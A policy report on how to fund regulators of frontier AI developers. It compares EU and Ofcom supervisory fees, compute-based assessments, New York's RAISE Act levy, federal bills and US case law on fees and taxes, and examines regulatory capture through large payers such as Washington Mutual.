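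On the same day, September 10, 2025, the court also annulled the fee for Facebook and Instagram, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Services Act* (2025). In both cases it temporarily kept the annulled decisions in effect. In TikTok's case it reasoned that immediate refunds to TikTok and others with the same complaint could leave the Commission without the means to do its work. The Commission has up to 12 months from the day the judgment becomes final to correct the fault.

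The Commission appealed against the Meta ruling on November 20, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*, and by March 2026 the TikTok ruling was also under appeal. Eleven cases over the fees were then pending, including challenges from Google, Amazon, the clothing retailer Zalando and the pornography site Stripchat. Several of the companies object to both the use of group-wide profits and the user counts, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026). The General Court has not settled the dispute over group-wide profits, because it annulled TikTok's fee without ruling on the company's objections to the cap or to the way other payers cover amounts above it.

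The lawsuits have not interrupted payments, and every company paid its 2025 fee on time. The year before, only Meta paid late, by eight days and with interest. An AI levy would need the same rule that companies must pay the fee even while they challenge it. Its drafters could also avoid the Commission's mistake by putting the method for measuring the base in the law, or in a regulation that the law clearly authorises.

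### Ofcom's single percentage

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, charges online services by revenue to fund its enforcement of the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires them to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful material. The UK government's *Guidance to the regulator about fees relating to the Online Safety Act* says that fees must meet but not exceed the cost of this work, so that it costs the taxpayer nothing overall. The fee rules took effect on December 11, 2025, and Ofcom carries any surplus over to the following year, according to Taylor Wessing's *UK Online Safety Act fees regime kicks off* (2026).

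Ofcom's *Online safety fees* explains that a company pays if its "qualifying worldwide revenue" is at least £250 million, unless its relevant UK revenue is below £10 million. SCL's *Ofcom publishes approach for setting fees and maximum penalties* (2025) says the base includes only global revenue from the relevant parts of regulated services. A company that runs a social network and also sells phones would count only what it earns from the network.

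Digital Watch's *Ofcom closes initial online safety fees notification window* describes a "single percentage approach", in which Ofcom divides the amount it needs by the payers' combined revenue and charges each payer the resulting percentage of its own revenue. This apportions the total by revenue, although the charge is expressed as a single rate. Ofcom's guide figure for 2026/27 is 0.02% to 0.03%. It could not confirm the rate until companies had reported their revenue, which they had to do by April 11, 2026, so payers could not calculate their exact bills in advance.

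Ofcom's rate is a percentage of revenue, while the EU's higher cap of 0.05% is a percentage of profit. For a company that keeps 20% of its revenue as profit, the EU cap equals 0.01% of revenue. Ofcom charges loss-making companies the same percentage as profitable ones.

A company that has just reached the threshold owes little, so it gains little by staying just below it. Mondaq's *Online safety regime fees and penalties consultation* puts the charge at about £50,000 for a company with £250 million of qualifying revenue, assuming a rate of 0.02%. At 0.03%, it would be £75,000. If developers instead paid equal shares, a fifth AI developer that joined the four in the example would owe $20 million as soon as it crossed the threshold.

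Two features of the British scheme would suit AI less well. Its first bills are based on 2024 revenue, which is tolerable for established platforms because their market shares change slowly. A regulator that used two-year-old figures for AI developers could overcharge firms in decline and undercharge new leaders. The scheme also charges on worldwide revenue, so the charges would add up if many countries copied it. If 20 countries each charged 0.025% of the same global revenue, a developer would owe 0.5% of it every year. National regulators could avoid this by charging only on domestic sales, or by agreeing to share the costs of testing the same model.

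### Paying for the years before the first bill

A new levy takes time to raise money. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, but 2026/27 is the first year for which Ofcom can charge. In between, the government had to define the revenue base and set the threshold, which the technology secretary agreed to in November 2025 (Kendall (2025), in *Implementation of the Online Safety Act*). Ofcom also had to have a statement of its charging principles in force before it could send a bill (Ofcom, *Statement of Charging Principles*).

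Ofcom still had to hire staff and write its codes of practice during those years. It paid for this with income from radio spectrum licences that would otherwise have gone to the Treasury. Schedule 10 of the Act provides for Ofcom to recover these start-up costs from the online companies through additional fees over several years, so the industry in effect repays a public loan.

An AI regulator could do the same. If the invented regulator spent $60 million before its first levy and recovered it over three years, it would add $20 million to the total each year. If firms paid by revenue, Firm A would pay $12 million of that and Firm D $400,000. This is fair to taxpayers but a little hard on newcomers, since a developer that enters in the third year helps to pay for work done before it existed. If a developer shuts down during the three years, the others have to pay the rest of its share. But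 without the loan, the regulator could not hire anyone until it had collected its first payment.

### Which developers belong to the class

Ofcom's threshold is based on revenue and the EU's on number of users. For frontier AI, legislators can also base a threshold on the computing used to train a model, which covers developers before they have any customers.

In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) proposes starting with any company that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 operations. He says only a handful of models on the market meet this threshold. He accepts that it measures the scale of training and not what a model can do, and wants a capability test to replace it eventually. He also describes an alternative, from a policy paper by Anthropic, that combines several financial tests of a company.

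A revenue threshold would leave out a well-funded laboratory that trains a powerful model but sells nothing. A computing threshold would include that laboratory but leave out a company that earns billions from applications built on other firms' models, though such a company may create little of the work that a frontier regulator does. Because the levy is meant to pay for oversight of the most capable models, it seems better to use computing to decide who should pay and revenue to decide how much. New York, however, has based its threshold on revenue.

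Thomas would have a government supervisor set the threshold, because existing developers have an interest in a low one, which would spread the cost over more payers and burden their smaller rivals. He would also allow companies to be added individually if they have clearly arranged their affairs to avoid the levy.

### Charging the companies that supply computing

Thomas proposes an assessment on compute providers, the companies that rent out data-centre capacity, rather than on developers. The money would fund a self-regulatory organisation for frontier AI, a private body that writes and enforces the industry's rules under a government supervisor. He expects the providers to pass the cost on to everyone who uses computing.

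The main attraction of a charge on computing is that it can cover models that a levy on developers would miss. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, and run it without paying the developer. If the developer is abroad or has no income, a levy on developers may collect nothing, but the charge on computing still applies if the model runs in an American data centre.

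Thomas also proposes that the law set a minimum and a maximum for the assessment, as percentages of spending on computing. He leaves the percentages open. If they were 0.05% and 0.2%, the organisation could raise between $50 million and $200 million from the four firms, which spend $100 billion on computing. If their spending tripled, it could raise between $150 million and $600 million. If their spending fell to $40 billion, the maximum would be $80 million, and an organisation with a budget of $100 million would have to make cuts.

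The minimum would stop a hostile supervisor from underfunding the organisation and, unlike a fixed appropriation, would grow as the industry trained larger models. But it could force the organisation to collect more than it could sensibly spend. The EU's slow recruitment suggests that this would be a problem in a year when spending on computing jumped. Thomas assumes that a good AI engineer is paid roughly $1 million a year, so even $100 million would hire no more than 100 of them and leave nothing for computing or offices.

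He also argues that the assessment would give any single developer less control over the organisation's funding. This is only partly convincing, because a few companies dominate the rental of computing. Google develops frontier models itself, and Amazon and Microsoft have large stakes in companies that do. The organisation would depend on fewer pure developers, but it would still depend on a small group of firms with an interest in its decisions.

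A charge on all computing would also be too broad, because a television company that streams films from rented servers would help pay for tests of AI models. Limiting the charge to specialised AI chips would mostly solve this problem, although hospitals and universities use the same chips for research.

A developer that owns its data centres is harder to tax because it has no invoice for rented computing. Exempting its computing would favour the largest companies, which can afford their own buildings and chips. To tax it, officials would have to price computing that nobody had sold, perhaps at the market rate for similar chips.

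### Who finally bears the cost

The company billed for an assessment may not be the one that bears its cost. Thomas assumes that compute providers would pass the whole assessment on to their customers, but how much they could pass on would depend on the market. Providers with spare capacity compete on price, which keeps their prices close to their costs, so a charge on all of them would probably reach their customers. When capacity is scarce, providers may already be charging as much as customers will pay, and the assessment would come out of their profits until they could build more capacity.

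Who pays also depends on existing contracts. Anthropic's filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. If such contracts fix the price, their clauses on new taxes would determine whether the developer or its supplier pays.

Either charge would add very little to an ordinary customer's bill. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and half of that goes on computing. If passed on in full, a 0.1% assessment on computing spending would add one cent a month, and a 0.1% levy on developers' revenue would add two cents.

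It would therefore be a mistake to choose a base mainly for its effect on consumers, because who is billed has a larger effect on politics. Customers who each lose a cent will not lobby or sue over it, but a company billed $60 million may well do both. Under Thomas's proposal, compute providers would still receive large bills, but a provider that can pass on the whole charge has less reason to fight it.

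### New entrants and avoidance

Each base is easy on some newcomers and hard on others, and each offers its own way out.

| Base | Effect on a new developer | Likeliest way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | The same bill as the market leader | Merge with another payer, so that two shares become one |
| Revenue | Small until it has customers | Sell AI as part of another product and credit the income to that product |
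| Computing spend | Large, possibly years before it has income | Train abroad, or in data centres that the law doesn't cover |
| Net income | Nothing while it loses money | Move profits to a company outside the group that counts |
| Users | Small until the product is popular | Sell through other companies' apps, whose users are hard to count |

Bundling is the most serious problem for a revenue base. When a company adds an AI model to its office software and charges one price for both, nobody can observe how much of that price is for the model. Ofcom requires companies that are only partly in scope to estimate their own qualifying revenue and give evidence that the division is "just and reasonable", according to Mondaq's *Ofcom sets out fees and penalties regime under the Online Safety Act*. A similar rule for AI would give companies that sell bundled products some discretion over how much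 revenue they count, which a laboratory that sells only AI would not have.

Apportionment limits the damage to the regulator but not to the other payers. If Firm A moved $10 billion of revenue to another product, its bill would fall from $60 million to about $55.6 million. The regulator would still get its $100 million, and the other three firms would pay the missing $4.4 million. Those firms would have good reason to complain, as Meta did, and their complaints could help officials find errors.

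A levy based on revenue or user numbers would miss a developer that keeps its best model for its own research. Including computing spend in the base would capture that developer, which is the best argument for doing so. But company accounts don't usually report computing spend as a single figure. A firm might rent capacity, buy chips that last for several years, or take computing from an investor in exchange for shares. The law would have to specify how to value each of these, and whether a $10 billion purchase of chips counts at once or over the chips' working life.

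A mixed base would reduce the gain from each of these tricks. If half of the $100 million were charged in proportion to revenue and half in proportion to computing, the four firms would pay $50 million, $27.5 million, $14 million and $8.5 million. Moving $10 billion of revenue off the books would then save Firm A about $2.2 million. But the law would be more complicated, and there would be two sets of figures to check. Firm D would also pay much more than under a levy based on revenue alone, so it would probably need a cap like the one at 0.2% of revenue, which would reduce its bill to $4 million.

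In the EU, companies must send the Commission their latest accounts by August 31. If a company doesn't provide the documents needed to calculate its cap, the Commission assumes that the cap doesn't apply, so a company that wants a lower bill has to prove that it qualifies. An AI law could similarly let officials make a high estimate of a developer's computing spend when it fails to supply audited figures. It would be sensible to give this job to tax officials or outside auditors, because the regulator's technical staff need developers' cooperation to test their models and will find it harder to get if they are also arguing with developers about their accounts.

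## Charges on AI developers in American law

New York can charge large AI developers for their own oversight from January 1, 2027. The state legislature decided who must pay and what the money is for, but left a state agency to set the amount each developer owes. Congress has not passed an equivalent law, and two federal proposals from the summer of 2026 would fund oversight in different ways.

### New York's levy

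Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's frontier AI law on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" must also have had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Act counts the revenue of affiliates, so a company can't get under the threshold by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary.

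Under section 1428, the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which mainly regulates banks and insurers, imposes a levy on large developers "in pro rata shares" to cover the cost of administering the Act, including "all direct and indirect costs". A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and "paying the required share".

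Large developers also pay for work that arises from smaller developers and the public. A smaller frontier developer, such as one with $400 million of revenue, pays nothing towards this work but must still report critical safety incidents, usually within 72 hours. Members of the public can report incidents too. DFS has to run the reporting system, review developers' reports, and publish a yearly summary from 2028.

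When Hochul signed an earlier version of the Act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought the Act closer to California's frontier AI law. But California's law has no comparable levy, so New York had no wording to copy, and the Act's levy provision is still very brief.

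### A share of what?

"Pro rata" means in proportion, but the Act doesn't specify in proportion to what. DFS could divide the cost by revenue, by number of models or by the time its staff spend on each developer. It might even argue for equal shares. The Act also sets no limit on a developer's bill, no total budget and no billing dates.

The four hypothetical firms from the discussion of levies all have enough revenue to qualify. If DFS had to recover $10.4 million from them in equal shares, each would owe $2.6 million. If they paid in proportion to revenue, Firm A, the market leader, would owe $6.2 million, and Firm D, the recent entrant, would owe $208,000.

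Developers' disclosure statements must identify the company, its offices, its main owners and three people whom officials can contact. The Act does not require the statements to include revenue or spending on computing. DFS would need one of those figures for most formulas for calculating the charge, but it can require further information and has broad power to make rules.

The department has already written a formula for cryptocurrency firms under a similar instruction. Each firm's annual charge is the sum of a "supervisory component" and a "regulatory component", according to the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Computation of Assessment*. DFS estimates how much oversight time each tier of firms needs. It sends four quarterly bills, each about a quarter of the estimated annual charge, and then a final bill that corrects the estimate, as Arnold & Porter (2023) explained.

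This method would suit AI fairly well. One part of each developer's charge could reflect the work that developer causes, and the other could be a share of general costs based on its size. The final correction would be useful because nobody can predict how many serious incidents DFS will have to examine in a year.

The AI levy can recover a wider range of costs than the charge on cryptocurrency firms, which pay only for expenses "solely attributable" to regulating them (*N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 23 § 102.1*). AI developers also pay indirect costs, such as a share of the department's offices, lawyers and computer systems. That is closer to the true cost of oversight, but it gives DFS more discretion over the bill, because there is no exact way to calculate how much of a shared legal team's work concerns AI.

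DFS would be wise to put its formula in a published rule before sending the first bill. New York's administrative procedure law generally treats a fee formula as a rule, which an agency must propose publicly and open to comment. The European Commission lost its case over TikTok's supervisory fee because it had not adopted its formula through the required rulemaking procedure.

### An office with half the budget it asked for

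The office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) administers the Act. Kaitlin Asrow, then the acting head of DFS, described it as a stand-alone office that DFS would support and that would be responsible for digital safety in general (Asrow, 2026, *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*).

The governor asked for $21.2 million for DIGIT in the fiscal year that began in April 2026. The legislature approved $10.4 million, according to the New York State Senate's *Adopted Budget Report* (2026). The legislature also rejected the governor's plan to regulate data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. This may explain part of the cut if DIGIT was going to regulate them.

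The cut probably saved taxpayers nothing. In earlier budget testimony, the New York State Department of Financial Services said that it was funded entirely by charges on the firms it regulates, not by the state's general fund. But New York's constitution lets the state spend money only if the legislature appropriates it, so legislators still decide how large DIGIT can be, even though a levy funds it. They have given it about as much as Congress gives CAISI.

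The levy should raise less than $10.4 million, because DFS may charge AI developers only for administering the RAISE Act, not for DIGIT's other work. Even the full $10.4 million would be small for the largest payers, equal to about 0.015% of a year's revenue for Anthropic at its third-quarter pace.

DIGIT has had little time to prepare. It announced its first full-time employee, Deputy Director Marc Gilman, on September 21, 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). On November 10, it opened the portal where large developers must register by January 1 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

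All this work took place before any developer could owe the levy. Unlike Britain's Online Safety Act, the RAISE Act has no provision for recovering start-up costs from industry later, and it refers only to the cost of administering obligations that do not begin until January. If DFS can't bill developers for the preparations, banks and insurers may have to pay for them, since assessments fund the department.

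The levy may not cover enforcement either. On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a new unit to pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. Only she can sue for the Act's largest penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. DFS collects the levy to cover "operating expenses", which most naturally means its own. On that reading, the levy would fund the office that reads developers' reports, and James would have to pay her lawyers from her ordinary budget.

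The department's record with cryptocurrency gives some reason for optimism about its independence. Asrow told legislators that she had tripled the size of the cryptocurrency team and collected more than $200 million through enforcement. She was describing her own work, but the penalties suggest that DFS will punish the firms that fund it. DFS gains little financially from large fines, because penalties go to the state's general fund.

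New York is also paying for AI safety research through a separate institution. In January 2026, the State University of New York (SUNY) announced a research center at its Binghamton campus to study the safety, security and transparency of AI systems. A $30 million donation led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, helped establish the center, and SUNY is adding $25 million, according to Hoodline's *New York Unveils Nation's First Independent AI Research Center at SUNY Binghamton* (2026).

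Together, the two sums are more than five times DIGIT's yearly budget. The center could develop tests that DIGIT lacks the staff to design, and it doesn't depend on a levy that developers might challenge. But the RAISE Act gives the center no power to demand a developer's records, and a large gift may not be repeated.

### If a developer refuses to pay

The Act makes payment a condition of operating in New York, but its specific penalties are much weaker than losing the right to operate there. A company that fails to register or correct false information can owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year. This daily penalty doesn't apply to a company that registers but doesn't pay its share.

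If a developer does not pay, DFS can hold a hearing and then demand "an amount equal to the assessments owed". This could mean a penalty on top of the debt, so that a developer with an unpaid bill of $2.6 million would owe $5.2 million. It could also mean only the original $2.6 million, in which case refusing to pay would cost very little. The attorney general cannot seek the million-dollar penalties for non-payment.

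James might instead ask a court to stop the developer from operating, using her general power to act against businesses that persistently break the law. A judge would probably hesitate to shut down a service with millions of users over a disputed bill. Unlike the EU's rules, the Act also doesn't require companies to pay a bill while they challenge it.

Developers that pay the levy may help to enforce it. DFS must publish a list of the large developers that have registered, so each one can see whether its share is larger because a rival has not registered.

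### Two federal texts

The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2029. That is about ten times its 2026 appropriation and, on IFP's assumptions about staff costs, enough for roughly 240 people. But appropriators could ignore the authorisation. The draft would also give the government wider powers to charge fees than the bill that followed in July.

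That bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, chosen by the commerce secretary. Within 180 days of enactment, the official would have to issue minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, rules for licensing independent verification organisations, and criteria for deciding when a change to a model is substantial. Verifiers would need a licence to assess the largest developers, and the official would have to judge each verifier's methods, staff and independence from the industry.

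The FRONTIER Act authorises no money for this work. The bill provides for fees, but they could cover only the cost of administering its subsection on registration. Keeping a register is one of the cheapest parts of oversight, and costs far less than employing experts to study dangerous models. If, for illustration, the new office cost $40 million a year and the register accounted for $1 million of that, fees would supply 2.5% of the budget and Congress would have to appropriate the other $39 million.

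Appropriators can provide money without an authorisation, because they can fund work that another law requires. But they would have no target amount, and a hostile administration could request very little and still say it was carrying out the law.

The bill's definitions are more useful than its funding provisions. To count as a large frontier developer, a company must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The table compares how these tests and New York's apply to four more hypothetical developers, all with models above the computing threshold.

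| Invented developer | Revenue last year | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Large in New York? | Large under the FRONTIER Act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market leader | $60 billion | $90 billion | $100 billion | Yes | Yes, and very large |
| Software company with a small AI laboratory | $600 million | $900 million | $800 million | Yes | No |
| Start-up with its first customers | $40 million | $60 million | $4 billion | No | Yes |
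| Laboratory that sells nothing | Nothing | Nothing | $5 billion | No | No |

The federal test is better at finding the start-up, whose spending suggests it might soon have a very capable model. But both tests miss the laboratory that sells nothing, because each requires some revenue. Dropping the revenue requirement from the federal test would allow it to cover the laboratory, and the spending threshold would still protect small companies.

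The bill also settles how to count spending on chips that a company buys in one year and uses for several. It includes money "paid or incurred", however the company treats it for accounting or tax purposes. Officials would still have to decide how much of a data centre's cost was for developing models and how much was for running finished models for customers, which the bill does not list as a development activity.

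The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The government could therefore drop firms from the list as training becomes cheaper, but could not add a small firm that found an inexpensive way to build a dangerous model.

Any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse. A member would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress under Democratic control, and its funding clauses could change substantially.

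### How federal law could end New York's levy

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws. It could end New York's levy without mentioning the levy, because DFS may recover only the cost of administering the Act's obligations. If a federal law cancelled all those obligations, DFS would have no further costs to recover, and if it cancelled only some, developers' bills should fall accordingly.

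DIGIT could not cut its costs as quickly as its income could fall. If it employed 40 people on the RAISE Act when Congress took over most of the work, it would still owe salaries and rent for several months, and developers could refuse to pay for duties that no longer existed. A federal law could prevent this shortfall by letting the state collect its final year's costs.

The RAISE Act lets DIGIT accept a federal incident-reporting rule as equivalent to its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. Developers could then follow the federal rule and send copies of their reports to New York. They would still owe the levy, but DIGIT would have less work to charge them for.

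The FRONTIER Act would give states some access to federal information by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive certain reports and referrals. In New York, this would help Attorney General Letitia James more than it would help DIGIT, the office that the levy funds. A larger role for her office would probably require more money from the state budget, while the income from developers stayed the same or fell.

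The Trump administration also opposes state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and created a task force to challenge state laws in court. An official told Spangler that the strictest states should not dictate national policy. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs Congress to override these laws or a judge to block them.

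Developers could challenge the levy itself in court, as well as the duties it pays for. The US Constitution limits how far a state may tax business that takes place elsewhere. If DFS divided its costs among developers according to their worldwide revenue, a developer might argue that New York was taxing sales in Texas or Japan. DFS could reply that it was dividing only New York's own costs, and that the total would stay the same however much the developers sold abroad. This defence would be stronger than the one available for a levy set at a fixed percentage of worldwide revenue, and stronger still if DFS kept clear records of what the work cost.

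### What a federal agency may charge and keep

Federal regulators face legal limits that do not apply to DFS. The first is that only Congress can authorise a tax, as distinct from a fee. In *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), the Supreme Court described a fee as a payment for something a person asks the government to do, such as granting a licence, that gives that person a benefit others don't share. A tax does not have to give the person paying it any such benefit.

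A charge for a test that a developer requests looks like a fee, but a yearly charge on every large developer looks more like a tax, since much of the benefit goes to the public. Such a levy can still be lawful, but Congress has to authorise it clearly, and an agency can't create one by calling it a fee.

The second limit is a rule, dating from 1849, that officials who receive money for the government must deposit it in the Treasury without first deducting their costs, unless another law says otherwise. Under the Constitution, no one can then withdraw it without an appropriation.

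If a developer paid CAISI $5 million for a difficult test, the money would go to the Treasury without a special law, and CAISI would have to pay for the test out of its existing budget. Congress already lets NIST, CAISI's parent agency, charge laboratories for services such as calibration and keep the proceeds. An AI law would need a similar clause for CAISI.

A general fee statute of 1952 sets the third limit. It lets any agency charge for "a service or thing of value" and requires the charges to be fair. In setting them, an agency may consider its costs, the value to the recipient and the public interest. The Supreme Court has read the statute narrowly, although its wording seems broad enough to allow charges that would pay for AI oversight.

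In the 1974 cable case, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had charged cable companies 30 cents a year per subscriber to recover the cost of regulating them. The Court held that the 1952 statute allowed charges based only on the value of the service to the company, not on the benefit to the public. On the same day, in *Federal Power Commission v. New England Power*, it rejected yearly charges on electricity and gas companies that had not asked for any particular service. The Federal Power Commission had in effect tried to impose a levy under a law on user fees.

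The 1952 statute could therefore support a charge for a voluntary CAISI test, but not a bill to every large developer for research, incident investigation and monitoring. In 1986 Congress solved this problem for the power commission's successor, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, by requiring it by law to recover all its costs through fees and annual charges. That law would be a good model for AI, although the energy regulator still needs an appropriation before it can spend.

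### How much Congress may leave to the agency

Congress may not give away its power to make laws, so when it lets an agency set a charge, it must provide an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Companies have argued that the rule should be stricter for taxes, because taxation is one of a legislature's most important powers.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected a stricter rule for delegating the power to tax in *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline* (1989). Congress had told the transportation secretary to charge pipeline operators for the cost of safety regulation. It listed the permitted bases for the charges, including length, volume and revenue, and limited the total to 105% of the programme's appropriation. The Court upheld the scheme and said it didn't matter whether the charges were fees or taxes.

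That law was much more detailed than New York's. A later case tested a looser law, which requires telephone companies to pay into a fund that subsidises service in rural areas, schools and libraries. In 2025 their contributions reached about 36% of their revenue from interstate and international calls. Congress set no rate or maximum, but it told the FCC to collect enough for "sufficient" support and described the services the fund should pay for.

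In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld the fund six to three. The majority reasoned that "sufficient" sets a maximum as well as a minimum, because the FCC may not raise more than the programme needs. It also thought that requiring a numerical limit would achieve little, since Congress could set an absurdly high one. Justice Neil Gorsuch and two colleagues dissented and would have required Congress to decide more about the size of the charge.

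A federal AI levy should therefore be lawful if Congress names the payers, describes the work the levy will fund and limits the total to the cost of that work. Setting a maximum rate would be politically sensible, and would also protect the levy if the Court later moved towards the dissenters' view. A clause that let officials charge developers whatever they considered appropriate, for AI safety in general, would be much easier to challenge in court.

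### The consumer bureau's standing budget

A regulator that passes these legal tests can still lose its funding. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010 after the financial crisis, draws its money from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and doesn't need a yearly appropriation. The law originally let the bureau's director request whatever was "reasonably necessary", up to 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation.

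Payday lenders argued that this arrangement violated the Constitution, but the Supreme Court rejected their argument by seven votes to two in May 2024. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation is simply a law that authorises spending from a particular source for particular purposes. Congress had passed such a law and didn't have to vote on the funding again every year.

The bureau's legal victory protected it from lenders, but politicians could still cut its funding. In February 2025 its new acting head, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would not take its next payment. The law set a maximum for these payments but no minimum, so a director who wanted a smaller agency could ask for nothing. In April the bureau's leaders tried to dismiss nearly 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 staff, and opponents went to court to stop them.

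In July 2025, Congress lowered the maximum from 12% to 6.5%. This cut the amount available that year from about $823 million to about $446 million. An earlier Senate version would have reduced the maximum to zero, but the Senate parliamentarian ruled that this provision didn't qualify for the special procedure the majority was using.

That procedure, called reconciliation, lets the Senate pass certain budget changes with a simple majority. The whole law passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50. Ordinary appropriations bills usually need 60 votes to overcome opposition, so in this case a standing budget was easier to cut than a yearly one. Taking an AI regulator out of the annual process would not necessarily put it beyond the reach of a narrow majority.

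The administration then argued that the Federal Reserve had no money the bureau could lawfully take. The law refers to the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", which government lawyers interpreted as profit, and it had made no profit since 2022. A federal judge rejected this reading in December 2025. If the government had won, the bureau's income would have depended on another body's profits, as it would under a profit-based levy.

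### The patent office's missing fees

The Patent and Trademark Office has relied almost entirely on applicants' fees since the early 1990s, but Congress decides each year how much the office can spend. When fees exceeded that amount, the government kept the rest and in effect used it to offset other spending. By common estimates, the office lost about $1 billion this way over two decades.

Inventors had paid for examinations that the patent office didn't have enough examiners to carry out promptly. By 2010, more than 700,000 applications were waiting for a first examination. Diverting fees was only one cause of the backlog, but the practice makes it hard to defend a charge as payment for a service.

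In 2011, Congress let the patent office set its own fees and created a reserve fund for any excess. Money in the fund can go only to the office, but the office still needs an appropriations law to spend it. In 2013, automatic budget cuts across the government withheld about $148 million of the office's fees, although applicants had paid them and the cuts did not reduce its workload.

Steady access to past fees has been more valuable, because the office had kept enough money from earlier years to stay open during the 2025 funding lapse. An AI regulator could get the same protection if the law let it keep unspent charges and use them without another vote. If it could keep the money but needed a vote to spend it, the regulator might have to close even if developers had paid every bill on time.

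## When a regulator depends on a few large payers

Very few companies train frontier models, and under most of the levy designs discussed so far, one or two of them would pay most of the levy. Officials might then consider what a strict decision would cost their agency. American bank supervision is the best place to look for evidence, because banks could choose their supervisor and often paid it.

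### From payment to influence

Money turns into influence through four steps:

1. One firm supplies so much of the regulator's income that officials couldn't quickly replace it.
2. The firm can plausibly withhold the money or put it at risk. It might leave, delay a submission, sue, or lobby legislators for a smaller budget.
3. Officials foresee this, even if nobody at the firm has made a threat.
4. They change a decision or, more often, a priority, such as which complaint to investigate first or how long to wait before imposing a penalty.

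A simple formula shows how the first two steps combine:

expected loss = firm's yearly payment × rise in the chance of losing it

Suppose Firm A, the invented market leader, pays $60 million a year, and officials think a strict ruling would make the firm 10 percentage points more likely to leave. The ruling would have an expected cost to the agency of $6 million a year, enough for about 14 people on IFP's assumptions. The same increase in risk for Firm D, which pays $2 million, would have an expected cost of $200,000. A large payment is much less dangerous if the law makes it hard for the firm to leave. If the ruling against Firm A added only one percentage point to the risk, the expected cost would be $600,000.

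Each way of funding a regulator interrupts these steps at a different point.

| Funding rule | Link it breaks | What a firm can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | The firm pays the regulator nothing | Lobby the legislators who set the budget |
| Fee for a voluntary review | None | Stop submitting models |
| Fee for a compulsory review | The firm can't sell without paying | Delay submissions or combine them |
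| Compulsory levy at a fixed rate | The firm can't stop paying while the law covers it | Leave, shift revenue elsewhere, or sue |
| Compulsory levy with apportionment | Losing one firm doesn't reduce the total | Sue, or join other payers in lobbying for a smaller total |

A lawsuit is less threatening to a regulator if the company must keep paying during the dispute. Drug companies also can't take their fees elsewhere, because only the FDA can grant American approval. This may be one reason there is so little evidence that payment alone changes the agency's decisions.

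### Banks that could choose their supervisor

A US bank's charter, its legal permission to operate, determines who supervises it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. A state-chartered bank answers to its state's banking department and to either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. Until 2011, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) oversaw thrifts, which are savings banks that specialise in home loans.

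The OCC, the OTS and the state departments charged the banks they supervised, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC did not charge for examinations. A bank could therefore move its fees from one agency to another by changing its charter. Large banks did change charters. According to *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013), JPMorgan Chase and its predecessor switched their main bank from a national charter to a state one and back between 1996 and 2010.

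Supporters of this system argued that it let banks escape overbearing officials and encouraged agencies to drop unnecessary rules. Critics, including Federal Reserve chairman Arthur Burns in 1974, feared that agencies would compete by being lax.

In March 2007 Countrywide, one of the largest US mortgage lenders, moved its bank from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). Countrywide may have wanted a softer supervisor, but a thrift charter also suited its home-loan business. The OTS already supervised Washington Mutual (WaMu), whose chief executive had called Countrywide "arguably the strongest competitor", so the move made the agency responsible for two of the country's most aggressive mortgage lenders.

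### Washington Mutual and the Office of Thrift Supervision

Washington Mutual (WaMu) had more than $300 billion in assets and supplied 12% to 15% of the Office of Thrift Supervision's (OTS) assessment revenue between 2003 and 2008, according to the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010). WaMu paid at least $30 million a year, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, while all thrifts together paid $267.3 million in 2008. The OTS oversaw about 765 institutions in 2009, so WaMu had been paying very roughly a hundred times the average.

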